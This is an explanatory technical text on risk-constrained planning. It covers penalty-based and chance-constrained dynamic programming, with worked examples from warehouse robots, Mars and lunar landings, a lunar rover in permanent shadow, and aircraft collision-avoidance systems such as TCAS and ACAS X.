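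The survival terms add up to 0.357 for the crossing and 0.010 for the detour, so the two routes have equal total weight when the risk penalty λ is about 35. The planner always crosses the zone when λ is below that value and always takes the detour when λ is above it, so no fixed λ produces this mixture of routes. The mixture arises because λ keeps moving past 35. Safe runs lower it until the robot crosses the zone again, and then a contact raises it.

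*SGPC* (2026) describes the same cycle in reinforcement learning. Once a policy is safe, the multiplier falls, the reward starts to dominate, and the policy may start violating the constraint again.

Arief and colleagues found that switching routes beat their best single policy for budgets of 0.20 and 0.10, with average costs of 25.49 and 29.35. In some of the ten warehouses, however, the contact rate could exceed the budget even though the average across all ten met it.

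The saving may also be smaller than it appears, because a better single policy might exist. The single policy was found by adjusting a penalty on risk until the policy met the budget. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) notes that this method usually leaves a gap between its solution and the true optimum when policies can't choose actions at random, and it uses a second search to close the gap.

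A mixture of policies can even meet limits that none of them meets alone. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) gives the example of a commuter who wants to get to work quickly but has limits on average spending and average effort. The only optimal policy is to run half the time and take a taxi the other half. Running every day would take too much effort, and always taking a taxi would cost too much.

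*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that, for long-run averages, a policy with K constraints never needs to choose at random in more than K states. With one constraint, the robot needs to choose at random at no more than one junction.

A more serious problem is deciding which policy to install once learning ends. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantee for these methods covers a random draw from all the policies produced during training. Any one of those policies may violate the constraint badly, and the last one, which engineers normally use, depends on where the oscillation stopped. Their method rewards the policy for some randomness, so that it shifts gradually as the penalty for violating the constraint changes, instead of jumping from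 one route to another. They prove that the final policy then comes close to meeting the constraint.

That final policy still makes random choices, and whether this is acceptable depends on what the budget is for. If an operator wants to limit total contacts over a year, the average is the right thing to control. If the operator wants to keep every trip from being too dangerous, the mixture fails, because each trip through the zone in the example has a 30% risk.

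*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) argues for policies without random choices because they are more predictable, citing a self-driving car that changes lanes at random as an example of unpredictable behavior. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard for most common constraints. With a chance constraint, even finding one that meets the limit is NP-hard. McMahan's method efficiently finds nearly optimal policies for limits on expected cost, but it can't handle chance constraints.

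### When the planner aimed for the failure state

In an early version of the warehouse study, value iteration steered the robot toward the failure state. The planner assumed that untried actions carried low penalties, and a run that ended in a contact incurred no further penalties, so ending in a contact kept the total low. Arief and colleagues fixed this by giving every method a known penalty for failure.

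They also argue that Dijkstra's algorithm offers some protection of its own. Its map contains no move into the failure state, so it can never return a route that is meant to end in a collision. But the uncorrected planner had the same protection, and more than a quarter of its runs still ended in a contact.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) show in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that assigning an infinite cost to failure is no help when every policy carries some risk, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost. For such cases, they propose maximising the probability of reaching the goal and using cost only to choose between equally safe policies. They also show that a high enough finite cost of failure gives the same result.

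If the failure cost is lower, reaching the goal can cost more than failing. Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up then and incur the failure cost. This makes sense for their example of a traveller who decides to miss a concert, but not for a robot that gives up by hitting someone or, as in the cliff example, by stepping off the edge.

The method has only been tested in simulation, on small maps with a handful of possible moves. The proof that its regret stays bounded assumes the planner updates its estimates until they converge, but in the experiments it stops after three rounds. The planner also has to be given the slip probability. For the move north in the worked example, the correction is proportional to that probability, so if the robot slipped twice as often as the planner assumed, the correction would be half as large as it should be.

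## Landing on Mars within a stated probability of failure

Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct their course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) give these thresholds as examples of the explicit limit on the probability of failure that most space missions want.

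These are joint chance constraints with risk bounds (Δ) of 9% and 4%. The warehouse robot stayed within its contact limit by adjusting the penalty on risk after each run. A lander has only one run, so its planner has to use the transition model to find the right penalty in advance.

The spacecraft also has to land without help from Earth. The Curiosity rover's landing in 2012 took 7 minutes, while a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth. Ono and colleagues therefore compute a complete policy before the landing and store it as a table, so the onboard computer only has to look up the action for the spacecraft's current state.

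### Why a penalty does not set a probability

Suppose a lander can aim for one of three sites. The planner scores each site by adding the distance the rover must drive after landing to a penalty of C metres times the probability that the landing fails. It picks the site with the lowest total.

| Site | Drive | Probability of failure | Lowest total when C is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 400 m | 12% | below 1,429 |
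| Middle | 500 m | 5% | between 1,429 and 5,000 |
| Far | 700 m | 1% | above 5,000 |

With a penalty of C = 1,000, the planner picks the near site, which is too risky for either rover. With C = 2,000, it picks the middle site, which is safe enough for Spirit but not for Opportunity. A designer can't tell from the penalty alone whether the chosen site will be safe enough, because the choice also depends on the length of the drives. If all three drives were twice as long, a penalty of 2,000 would lead the planner to the near site.

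Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, consider enforcing the limit exactly with a penalty that is zero if the mission's probability of failure is at most Δ and infinite otherwise. They show that ordinary value iteration can't use this penalty, because value iteration averages over outcomes at every step. That averaging works only if the penalty for an average risk equals the average of the penalties for the individual risks, which isn't true of this penalty.

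Suppose Δ is 1%, and a gust determines whether the rest of the landing has a risk of 0 or 2%, with equal probability. The overall risk is 1%, so the penalty should be zero. But a risk of 2% has an infinite penalty, so the average of the two penalties is infinite. The average penalty equals the penalty for the overall risk when the penalty is linear in the probability of failure, which amounts to a fixed penalty per failure. Ono and colleagues keep the fixed penalty but compute its size automatically.

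### From a joint constraint to a price of risk

Let Iₖ be 1 if the state at step k is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The joint chance constraint limits the probability that at least one of I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ is 1. To penalize this probability exactly, the planner would need to check at each unsafe step whether an earlier state in the run was also unsafe. The ordinary state does not contain that information.

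Ono and colleagues instead limit the sum of the risks at each step, which is the expected number of violations:

E[I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ] ≤ Δ

By Boole's inequality, any policy that meets this limit also meets the joint chance constraint.

The next step is to attach a price of risk, λ, to each expected violation. The planner then minimises the *Lagrangian*:

E[cost] + λ · (E[I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ] − Δ)

If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at most the policy's cost. The lowest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore a lower bound on the cost of the best acceptable policy. This holds for every λ, and the most useful λ gives the highest bound.

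For a fixed λ, the planner can use *dynamic programming*, the family of methods that includes value iteration. It works backwards from the last step:

Jₖ(x) = minᵤ { gₖ(x,u) + λ · Iₖ(x) + E[Jₖ₊₁(x′)] }

Here gₖ(x,u) is the cost of action u in state x, and x′ is the next state. The only difference from value iteration is the charge of λ in unsafe states. A second backward pass gives the expected number of violations under the resulting policy, r(λ). Raising λ never increases r(λ), so the planner can search for the right price:

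1. Solve the problem with λ = 0. If r(0) is at most Δ, the cheapest policy is already safe enough.
2. Find the policy with the fewest expected violations. If even this policy exceeds Δ, report that there is no solution.
3. Otherwise, find one price that is too low and one that is high enough, and try a price between them.
4. Replace one of the two prices with the new one, depending on whether it met the limit. Repeat until the possible error is small enough, and return the policy for the higher price.

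Ono and colleagues choose each new penalty for failure with Brent's method, which is at least as fast as halving the interval every time. It usually needs 10 to 30 rounds.

In the three-site example, the search for Spirit's limit converges to a penalty of 1,429 and returns the middle site. For Opportunity's limit, it converges to a penalty of 5,000 and returns the far site.

The search can miss the best choice. Suppose a fourth site has a 650 m drive and a 4% risk. It would be the best site for Opportunity, but whatever penalty the search puts on risk, the middle or far site has a lower total. The planner therefore picks the far site, which is safe enough but requires 50 m more driving. This loss is a *duality gap*. Choosing randomly between sites could close the gap, as in the warehouse, but an average over many runs means little for a single landing.

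### How much Boole's inequality gives away

Suppose a spacecraft has a 5% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of three steps. These chances add up to 15%, but the true probability of at least one violation depends on how the steps are related.

| Relation between the steps | Sum over steps | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| No run has more than one violation | 15% | 15% |
| The steps are independent | 15% | 14.3% |
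| One gust decides all three | 15% | 5% |

When the steps are independent, the sum of their risks is only slightly higher than the true probability of failure, and the error shrinks as the risks get smaller. With three steps at 0.5% each, the sum is 1.5% and the true probability is 1.49%. If a single gust determines the outcome of all three steps, the sum is three times too high. With a limit of 10%, the planner would then reject a policy whose true risk is 5%, because the sum would be 15%.

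A lander touches down only once. If touchdown is the only point at which it can fail, the sum equals the true probability.

### Tests on obstacle maps, Mars and the Moon

Ono and colleagues first tested the method on a vehicle that had to cross a 100-by-100 grid with obstacles within 50 steps. Each move had a normally distributed error. On one map, the vehicle went through a narrow gap when the risk bound was 10%, and through a wider gap when it was 1% or 0.1%. At 0.01%, it took an even longer route.

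Over 100 random maps, the planned path averaged 82.6 cells with a 1% limit on the probability of failure and 87.2 cells with a 0.01% limit. Making the limit a hundred times stricter lengthened the average path by less than 6%.

On one of the maps, they also compared the risk that the planner had calculated with the failure rate in 10,000 simulated runs.

| Risk bound | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
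| Calculated sum over steps | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Measured failure rate | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The calculated sums are below the bounds because of the duality gap and the tolerance of the search. Ono and colleagues attribute the difference between the sums and the measured rates to Boole's inequality. The measured rate of 0.06% corresponds to only about six failures, too few to rule out a true rate slightly above 0.1%. The evidence that the policy meets the 0.1% bound therefore comes mainly from the calculation, which depends on the transition model being right.

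The Mars test used a real map of the East Margaritifer site. The map covered 2 km by 2 km at a resolution of one metre, which gives four million possible landing points. In each of the simulated landing's three stages, the spacecraft could shift its predicted landing point by a limited distance, and a random error then displaced that point.

| Stage | Largest correction | Error (three standard deviations) |
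|---|---|---|
| Entry | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
| Hazard avoidance | 6 m | 2 m |

The later stages can correct only a small part of a large error at entry, so the initial target has to allow for that error. A deterministic planner would aim for the hazard-free square metre with the shortest drive, even if rocks surrounded it.

The planner tried to minimize the driving distance from the landing point to a given number of scientific targets, chosen from nine labelled A to I.

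| Risk bound | Price of risk, λ | Calculated risk | Expected drive | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 | 0.990% | 637.8 m | Near D |
| 0.1% | 801 | 0.016% | 644.8 m | Near E |
| 0.01% | 911 | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | Near E |

The area around E has fewer obstacles. Aiming there instead of near D cut the risk by a factor of about 60 and added only 7 m to the expected drive.

With the limit set at 0.1%, the policy's risk of failure was less than a fifth of that limit. When the penalty on failure passes about 800, the best aim point jumps from D to E and the risk drops sharply, so no penalty gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. The loss was small here, since by the method's error bound a better policy could have shortened the expected drive by at most 0.67 m.

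The search took an average of about three minutes across 40 random arrangements of the targets. Ono and colleagues also tested a simplified landing with one stage, for which they could find the best aim by trying all four million possible aims. The method's result was within its error bound in all 100 trials and optimal in 24. Preparing the hazard map takes more work, because people typically have to identify hazards by hand in orbital images.

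In the lunar test, the planner also chose the route from Earth. Some slow routes that save fuel let the lander arrive at a steeper angle, which shrinks the area where it might come down. With a risk bound of 10% and a limit of ten days on the journey, the best arrival angle was 40 degrees and the expected drive was 676.5 m. With a limit of 100 days, the angle was 73 degrees and the drive 648.5 m. (The simulation reused the Martian terrain.)

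### Dividing the risk among the steps

Dynamic programming needs a value for every state, and the number of states multiplies with each quantity added to the state. This makes it impractical for an aircraft whose state includes position and velocity in three dimensions. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) presents p-Sulu, a planner that does not use a grid of states. It assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed errors, and it returns a sequence of controls instead of a policy.

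Their main example is a small automated aircraft that carries passengers from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. It must spend 5 to 10 minutes over a scenic area on the way, and avoid a storm and several no-fly zones. The passengers can set a separate limit on the probability of each kind of failure, such as 1% for missing the scenic area or the destination and 0.0001% for entering a forbidden zone.

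An earlier planner, Sulu, kept replanning from the latest measurements but ignored uncertainty when it made each plan. Ono, Williams and Blackmore explain that this is particularly risky for an optimised plan, because the optimal deterministic plan usually lies on the boundary of one or more constraints, as the shortest path does when it passes the corner of a no-fly zone. Even a tiny error can then cause a violation.

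In *risk allocation*, the planner divides the total bound Δ on the probability of failure into a share for each step, so that δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ = Δ. By Boole's inequality, the plan meets the total bound if each step's probability of failure stays within its share.

Each share determines a safety margin. Suppose the aircraft's position has a standard deviation of 1 m and it is flying beside a long wall. To keep the risk of hitting the wall at 0.1%, its planned path must stay at least 3.09 m from the wall. Once the planner has calculated these margins, it can treat the problem as deterministic, but with thicker obstacles.

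Earlier methods gave every step the same share. With ten steps and a total bound of 1%, each step gets 0.1% and a margin of 3.09 m. If only one step passes a tight corner and the other nine are in open space, the planner can instead give the corner 0.91% and each of the other steps 0.01%. The margin at the corner shrinks to 2.36 m, which shortens the path. The other margins grow to 3.72 m, but the open space has enough room for them that the path doesn't get longer.

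*Iterative risk allocation*, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, finds such a division. It starts with equal shares and plans a path. If the path stays further from the obstacles than a step's margin requires, that step is not using its full share. The algorithm transfers part of the unused risk to the steps where the path touches the margin, plans again, and repeats until the path stops improving.

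Obstacles make the problem harder because the aircraft can pass them on different sides, and the planner has to search through the combinations. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) notes that computing time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles, which limits the method to simple environments.

### When one failure counts several times

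Summing the probability of a violation over steps works badly if the agent stays unsafe after its first violation. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three steps and two policies of equal cost. One policy has a 0.1 probability of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe, and the other has a 0.2 probability of becoming unsafe at the last step.

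The expected number of violations is 0.3 for the early-risk policy and 0.2 for the late-risk one. The method that Ono and colleagues used for the Mars landing would therefore choose the late-risk policy, which fails twice as often, whenever the penalty per violation is above zero. With a risk bound of 0.15, the method would report that no solution exists, even though the early-risk policy meets the bound.

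An exact method has to keep track of whether a violation has already happened. Wang and Gros do this by adding a function to the state. For each possible location, the function gives the probability that the agent is there and has been safe so far. This makes dynamic programming exact, but the planner then has to consider every possible function. Wang and Gros illustrate the method only with a two-step example.

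Schmid and colleagues show that the planner needs only a single yes-or-no flag to record whether a violation has occurred. The flag starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. If it is 0 at the end of the run, the planner applies a penalty λ once. The expected penalty is therefore λ times the probability of any violation, so dynamic programming and the search for λ work without Boole's inequality. The best policy may still have to choose at random between two deterministic ones.

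They compared the two methods on a simulated vehicle in two environments. Lower costs are better.

| Environment | Required probability of safety | Cost, summing over steps | Cost, with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Second | 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| Second | 10% | 4,113 | 1,522 |

The savings are largest at levels of risk that no space mission would accept. If the agent can avoid risk completely, the difference between the methods disappears as the required safety approaches 100%.

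The sum can also make a solvable problem look impossible. In another test, the planner had to set catches in a fishery so that the stock stayed above a minimum for 100 time steps with a probability of 75%. Below this minimum, the stock almost never recovers, so a single collapse can count as dozens of violations. No policy met the limit when the planner summed over steps, but using the flag solved this problem.

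These methods need a fixed horizon. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, published in August 2026, describes solving the problem over an unlimited horizon without conservative approximations as an open challenge. Some unlimited-horizon problems, such as the endless patrol along the edge of the cliff, have no solution.

### Policies that fail on purpose

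A drawback of the exact method is that further violations carry no penalty once the flag is 0, so the policy then minimises only travel cost. In the first environment, a vehicle that had strayed into the unsafe area kept driving through it, whereas one penalised for every unsafe step left as quickly as it could. So although summing over steps exaggerates the probability of failure, it can lead to better behaviour after a violation.

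An optimal policy may also fail deliberately from the start. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single decision. An agent can do nothing, which has no cost but counts as a failure, or make an attempt that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. It has to succeed in at least 25% of runs. The lowest-cost policy is to toss a coin and make the attempt only if it lands heads. This meets the requirement exactly, but the agent doesn't try in half of its runs.

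The same behaviour appeared in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target on 60% of runs. With the standard method, the robot often saved energy by staying near the start. The proposed alternative minimises only the cost of successful runs.

| Map | Failed runs, standard | Successful runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
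| Narrow slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Round obstacles | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

The new method raised the cost of failed runs because the robot was now trying to reach the target. It lowered the cost of successful runs because the robot used its permitted risk to take shortcuts.

If the method only ignored the cost of failed runs, the planner could crash the robot deliberately when a run's cost was getting high, so that the cost wouldn't count. The new method therefore also lets the planner leave high-cost successful runs out of both the total cost and the success rate, so there is no advantage in crashing. This requires the state to include the cost so far, which multiplied the number of states by 225 in these tests.

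The right choice depends on the consequences of failure. A building that gets too warm for an hour still saves energy, but, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues point out, an aircraft's fuel consumption no longer matters if it crashes.

The Mars test seems to have had the same problem. As Ono and colleagues describe it, a landing on a hazard incurs the penalty λ but apparently no driving distance. With λ at 725, a crash would then be only about 87 m worse than the average landing. If λ were lower than the shortest drive, the planner would aim for a rock, just as the robot on the cliff stepped off the edge when the penalty for falling was too low. The risk bound prevents this because the search raises λ until the policy is safe enough.

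A bound that applies only at the start of a mission can also permit recklessness later. Suppose the bound is 2%, and there is a 4% chance of a fault that leaves a rover in a difficult position. After the fault, the policy may take a 50% risk, since 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, even if the rover could retreat with a risk of only 1%.

### A rover in permanent shadow

Lamarre and colleagues address this problem for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. Some craters there contain areas that never receive sunlight, where probes have detected water. The rover has to enter the dark, take measurements and return to sunlight before its battery runs out.

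Random faults can stop the rover on the way. The simulations assume an average of one fault for every 5 km of driving, and each one takes ten hours to resolve. A fault is a slip in time, because the rover ends up in a valid place but much later than planned. The delay may do no harm in sunlight, but in the dark each fault uses 800 of the battery's 7,000 watt-hours.

Any plan that enters the shadow carries some risk, because enough faults in a row could drain a battery of any size. A worst-case constraint, or a safe set like the one for the rover on unknown ground, would therefore keep the rover out of the shadow altogether. Lamarre and colleagues instead set a risk bound of 2%.

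They compared two plans for visiting five places in and around Cabeus Crater. One came from TEMPEST, an existing planner that ignores faults, and the other from a version they had modified to limit the risk.

| Plan | Distance | Duration | Highest risk along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring faults | 7,453 m | 53.4 hours | 23% |
| With a 2% bound | 7,933 m | 55.9 hours | 1.7% |

A 7,453 m drive has a 77% chance of at least one fault, so the first plan usually falls behind schedule. It is riskiest near the first stop, where the rover can have very little energy left while far from sunlight. The safer plan is only half a kilometre and two and a half hours longer.

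The modified planner applies the bound at every point along the planned route, not just at the start. It searches backwards from the destination and discards any state from which the risk is more than 2%. To calculate the risk after a fault, it assumes that the rover switches to a recovery policy, which ignores the scientific goals and maximises the chance of reaching safety. When a fault happens, the planner first looks for a new plan that meets the bound. The rover uses the recovery policy only if there isn't one.

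Applying a fresh 2% bound after each fault could push the total risk above 2%. Suppose half of all faults leave the rover with an unavoidable risk of 3.5%, and the other half leave it with a risk of 0.5% if it retreats. The average risk after a fault is then 2%. But if the rover carries on in the milder cases and accepts the full 2%, the average rises to 2.75%.

This did not violate the bound in the simulations. Lamarre and colleagues ran 10,000 trials and compared their planner with the one Ono and colleagues had used for the Mars landing.

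| Planner | Average science reward (about 1 per stop) | Missions lost | Time to first solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | 2.79 | 0.8% | 2 hours |
| Lamarre and colleagues | 2.77 | 1.5% | 30 minutes |

Both planners kept losses below 2%, and the rover visited fewer than three of the five places on average. The older method was slower because it repeatedly solved a problem with 6.9 million states. The newer one used dynamic programming only for the recovery policy, which had 1.2 million states.

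In a longer simulated mission with a 5% bound, the rover visited both of its targets and reached safety despite six faults. In another run of the same mission with six faults, it also visited both targets but could no longer reach safety. The danger depends on where and when faults happen as well as how many there are.

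## Aircraft collision warnings and pilots who respond late

The lunar rover lost ten hours to each fault, but in an aircraft collision warning, a pilot's delay of a few seconds can be fatal. An airliner's warning system tells the pilot to climb or descend but doesn't steer the aircraft, and the pilot may respond late, weakly or not at all. These responses are slips in the planning problem, because the planner's action was "climb" but the aircraft may still be level several seconds later.

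Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When one of them, the *intruder*, comes too close, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb", which pilots must follow. TCAS is the last layer of protection, after flight route design and air traffic control. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) report in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, to about one per 650 million flight hours. They count TCAS among the important reasons for the improvement over the last three decades.

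### A fixed five-second delay

TCAS chooses an advisory in three steps:

1. Extend the current path of each aircraft in a straight line. If the aircraft will soon pass too close to each other, an advisory is necessary.
2. Simulate a climb and a descent. In both cases, assume that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Choose the direction that gives more separation.
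3. Simulate stronger and weaker advisories in that direction, and choose the weakest one that gives enough separation.

This is a deterministic model. Its designers knew that pilots and sensors would not always match it, so they added many rules for handling surprises, including when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. TCAS also repeats its calculations throughout the encounter, much as FF-Replan made a new plan after each slip. But it picks each advisory as though the pilot will respond on time, and by the time a late response is obvious, there may be too little time to correct it.

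Hand-written rules also cover only the situations their designers anticipated. In 2002, when two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, on a controller's instruction, while the second descended as TCAS advised. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb, but its rules did not allow a reversal in that situation.

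Engineers later added a rule for this case. Such changes are slow because adjusting even one rule slightly can affect collision risk and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. The latest version of TCAS, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

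### Putting the pilot in the transition model

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, replaced the rules with an MDP. One aircraft has the warning system and the intruder does not. The outcome to avoid is a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The state has seven variables:

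- the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft
- the vertical speed of each aircraft (two variables)
- the horizontal distance between them, their relative horizontal speed, and the direction of that relative motion (three variables)
- the advisory on display, together with what the pilot is currently doing about it

The last variable lets the planner account for late responses. After a first advisory, the pilot has a 1/6 chance of starting to follow it immediately, and the same chance in each later second until they respond. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about a third of pilots take longer, and one in six takes at least ten seconds.

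If the system changes its advice, the chance of responding is 1/4 per second, which gives an average delay of three seconds. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two models of what the pilot does in the meantime. In the *linear* model, the pilot follows no advisory at all until the new one takes effect. In the *quadratic* model, a pilot who was following the old advisory carries on with it. (The names refer to how the number of response states grows with the number of advisories. The linear model has 13 and the quadratic model has 49.)

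A near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 1. Issuing an advisory carries a penalty of 0.01, reversing it adds another 0.01, and strengthening it adds 0.009. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of one millionth, which favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed. With these penalties, a single advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. As with the penalty for falling off the cliff, designers have to adjust these penalties and check the results, in this case by simulation.

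The linear model has about 472,000 possible vertical states, each of which can occur with any of 730,000 horizontal states. That makes about 345 billion combinations, too many for ordinary dynamic programming. But the advisories affect only vertical motion, so Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer could split the problem:

1. For each horizontal state, calculate Dₖ, the probability that the aircraft will first come close horizontally in k seconds.
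2. For each k, use dynamic programming to calculate Jₖ(v,a), the expected cost of advisory a in vertical state v if they come close in exactly k seconds.
3. In flight, look up both tables and choose the advisory with the lowest average cost, Σₖ Dₖ · Jₖ(v,a).

An extra term covers cases where the aircraft take more than 39 seconds to come close. Computing the tables took less than 15 minutes on one processor core, and the onboard computer only looks up values and averages them.

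### Estimating whether the pilot is complying

The system can't observe directly whether the pilot has started to respond. It therefore keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each possible response, and updates it every second:

new probability of s′ ∝ p(observed vertical speed | s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s,a) · (old probability of s)

The sum uses the response model to predict what the pilot is doing now. The other factor measures how well each possibility explains the aircraft's latest movement.

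Suppose the system has just advised a climb, so the predicted probability that the pilot is responding is 1/6, or 17%. A responding pilot would raise the vertical speed by about 8 feet per second in the first second, and one who isn't responding would leave it unchanged on average. In both cases, random variation has a standard deviation of 3 feet per second. If the speed rises by 6 feet per second, the probability that the pilot is responding goes up to 54%, and another rise of 6 takes it to 91%. If the speed doesn't change in the first second, the probability drops below 1%. In an example that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated, the estimate moved more slowly and reached 95% ten seconds after the pilot began to respond.

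The system then averages the cost of each advisory over the belief state. This is an approximation because it assumes the pilot's response will be known with certainty from the next second on. Hindsight optimization relied on a similar assumption in the corridor with two doors.

### How late responses change the best advice

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and on course to meet. Once the pilot responds, climbing 100 feet takes about six seconds, accelerating at a quarter of g to the advised climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot always takes five seconds to respond, an advisory works if the system issues it at least 11 seconds before the aircraft would meet. If the delay follows the 1/6 rule, no lead time guarantees that the advisory will work.

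| Seconds before the aircraft meet | Chance that the advisory works, fixed delay | Chance that it works, random delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 42% |
| 11 | 100% | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% |
| 30 | 100% | 99% |

Now suppose the system cannot determine 20 seconds before a possible encounter whether the aircraft will meet, but will be able to 11 seconds before. A planner with the fixed-delay model always waits, because in that model waiting carries no risk and may make an alert unnecessary.

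With the random-delay model, waiting raises the chance of failure from 6% to 33% if the danger is real. With a penalty of 0.01 per alert, the planner should issue the advisory at 20 seconds if the probability that the aircraft will meet is above about 3.6%. The random-delay model also predicts some benefit from an advisory at 8 seconds, when the fixed-delay planner issues none because its model predicts no benefit.

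In a simplified system that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, the optimal policy also gives no advice in the last five seconds before a potential collision if the model assumes that pilots respond after exactly five seconds. If the model allows for immediate responses, the policy keeps giving advice closer to the potential collision.

Uncertainty about where the aircraft will be can also justify waiting. If the intruder is at almost the same altitude, it may be best to see which aircraft ends up higher before choosing a direction. Waiting avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advisories that the system would later have to reverse. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

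The best advice also depends on how pilots respond when their instructions change. Suppose a pilot is descending as advised, but the intruder is now below. In the quadratic model, the pilot may keep descending for several seconds after being told to climb, so the system has to reverse its advice earlier than in the linear model. Advising the pilot to descend faster is also sometimes worthwhile in the quadratic model, because a pilot who is slow to react keeps descending in the meantime. In the linear model, the same advice has a 3/4 chance of making the pilot abandon the descent, and the optimal policy never gives it in the situation that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer plotted.

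### Half a million simulated encounters

To measure the effect on safety, the researchers compared TCAS with three optimised policies. One assumed that pilots respond after a fixed delay, and the others used the linear and quadratic models. All three allowed for random movements of both aircraft, so the fixed-delay policy ignored only the randomness in the pilot's response. The researchers simulated half a million encounters using a statistical model based on nine months of radar recordings, and tested every system with each kind of pilot.

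The table gives near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters, and the share of encounters in which the system issued an advisory.

| System | Fixed-delay pilots | Linear-model pilots | Quadratic-model pilots | Encounters with an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for the linear model | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Optimised for the quadratic model | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
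| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

When pilots responded exactly as assumed, the fixed-delay policy was about as safe as the linear policy. The standard errors averaged about 10% of the estimates, so the estimates of 5.8 and 5.9 are indistinguishable. When pilots followed the linear model instead, the fixed-delay policy had almost twice as many near collisions as the linear policy. Avoiding these extra near collisions required advisories in only 1.4% more of the encounters.

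The hand-written rules in TCAS don't seem to have made it less sensitive to late responses. Its near-collision rate was 2.4 times as high with linear-model pilots as with fixed-delay pilots, and the ratio was the same for the fixed-delay policy, which had no such rules.

The comparison with TCAS may favour the optimised policies, because some TCAS rules compensate for sensor errors, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer left realistic sensor errors for later work. The comparison among the three optimised policies doesn't have this problem, because they differ only in the pilot model.

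### ACAS X

In 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a successor to TCAS based on these methods. Like the 2011 system, it uses tables that a computer optimised in advance, and its pilot model includes a wide range of response delays. There are versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), drones (ACAS Xu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr).

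Holland and colleagues compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS in millions of simulated encounters. They measured the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also caused half as many near collisions as TCAS. In simulations based on more than 100,000 real encounters, it issued fewer than half as many reversals and at most half as many alerts in total.

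Reducing the number of alerts matters because most TCAS alerts are unnecessary. More than 80% of those recorded around busy US airports happened during normal operations, often when two aircraft were safely passing 500 feet apart vertically.

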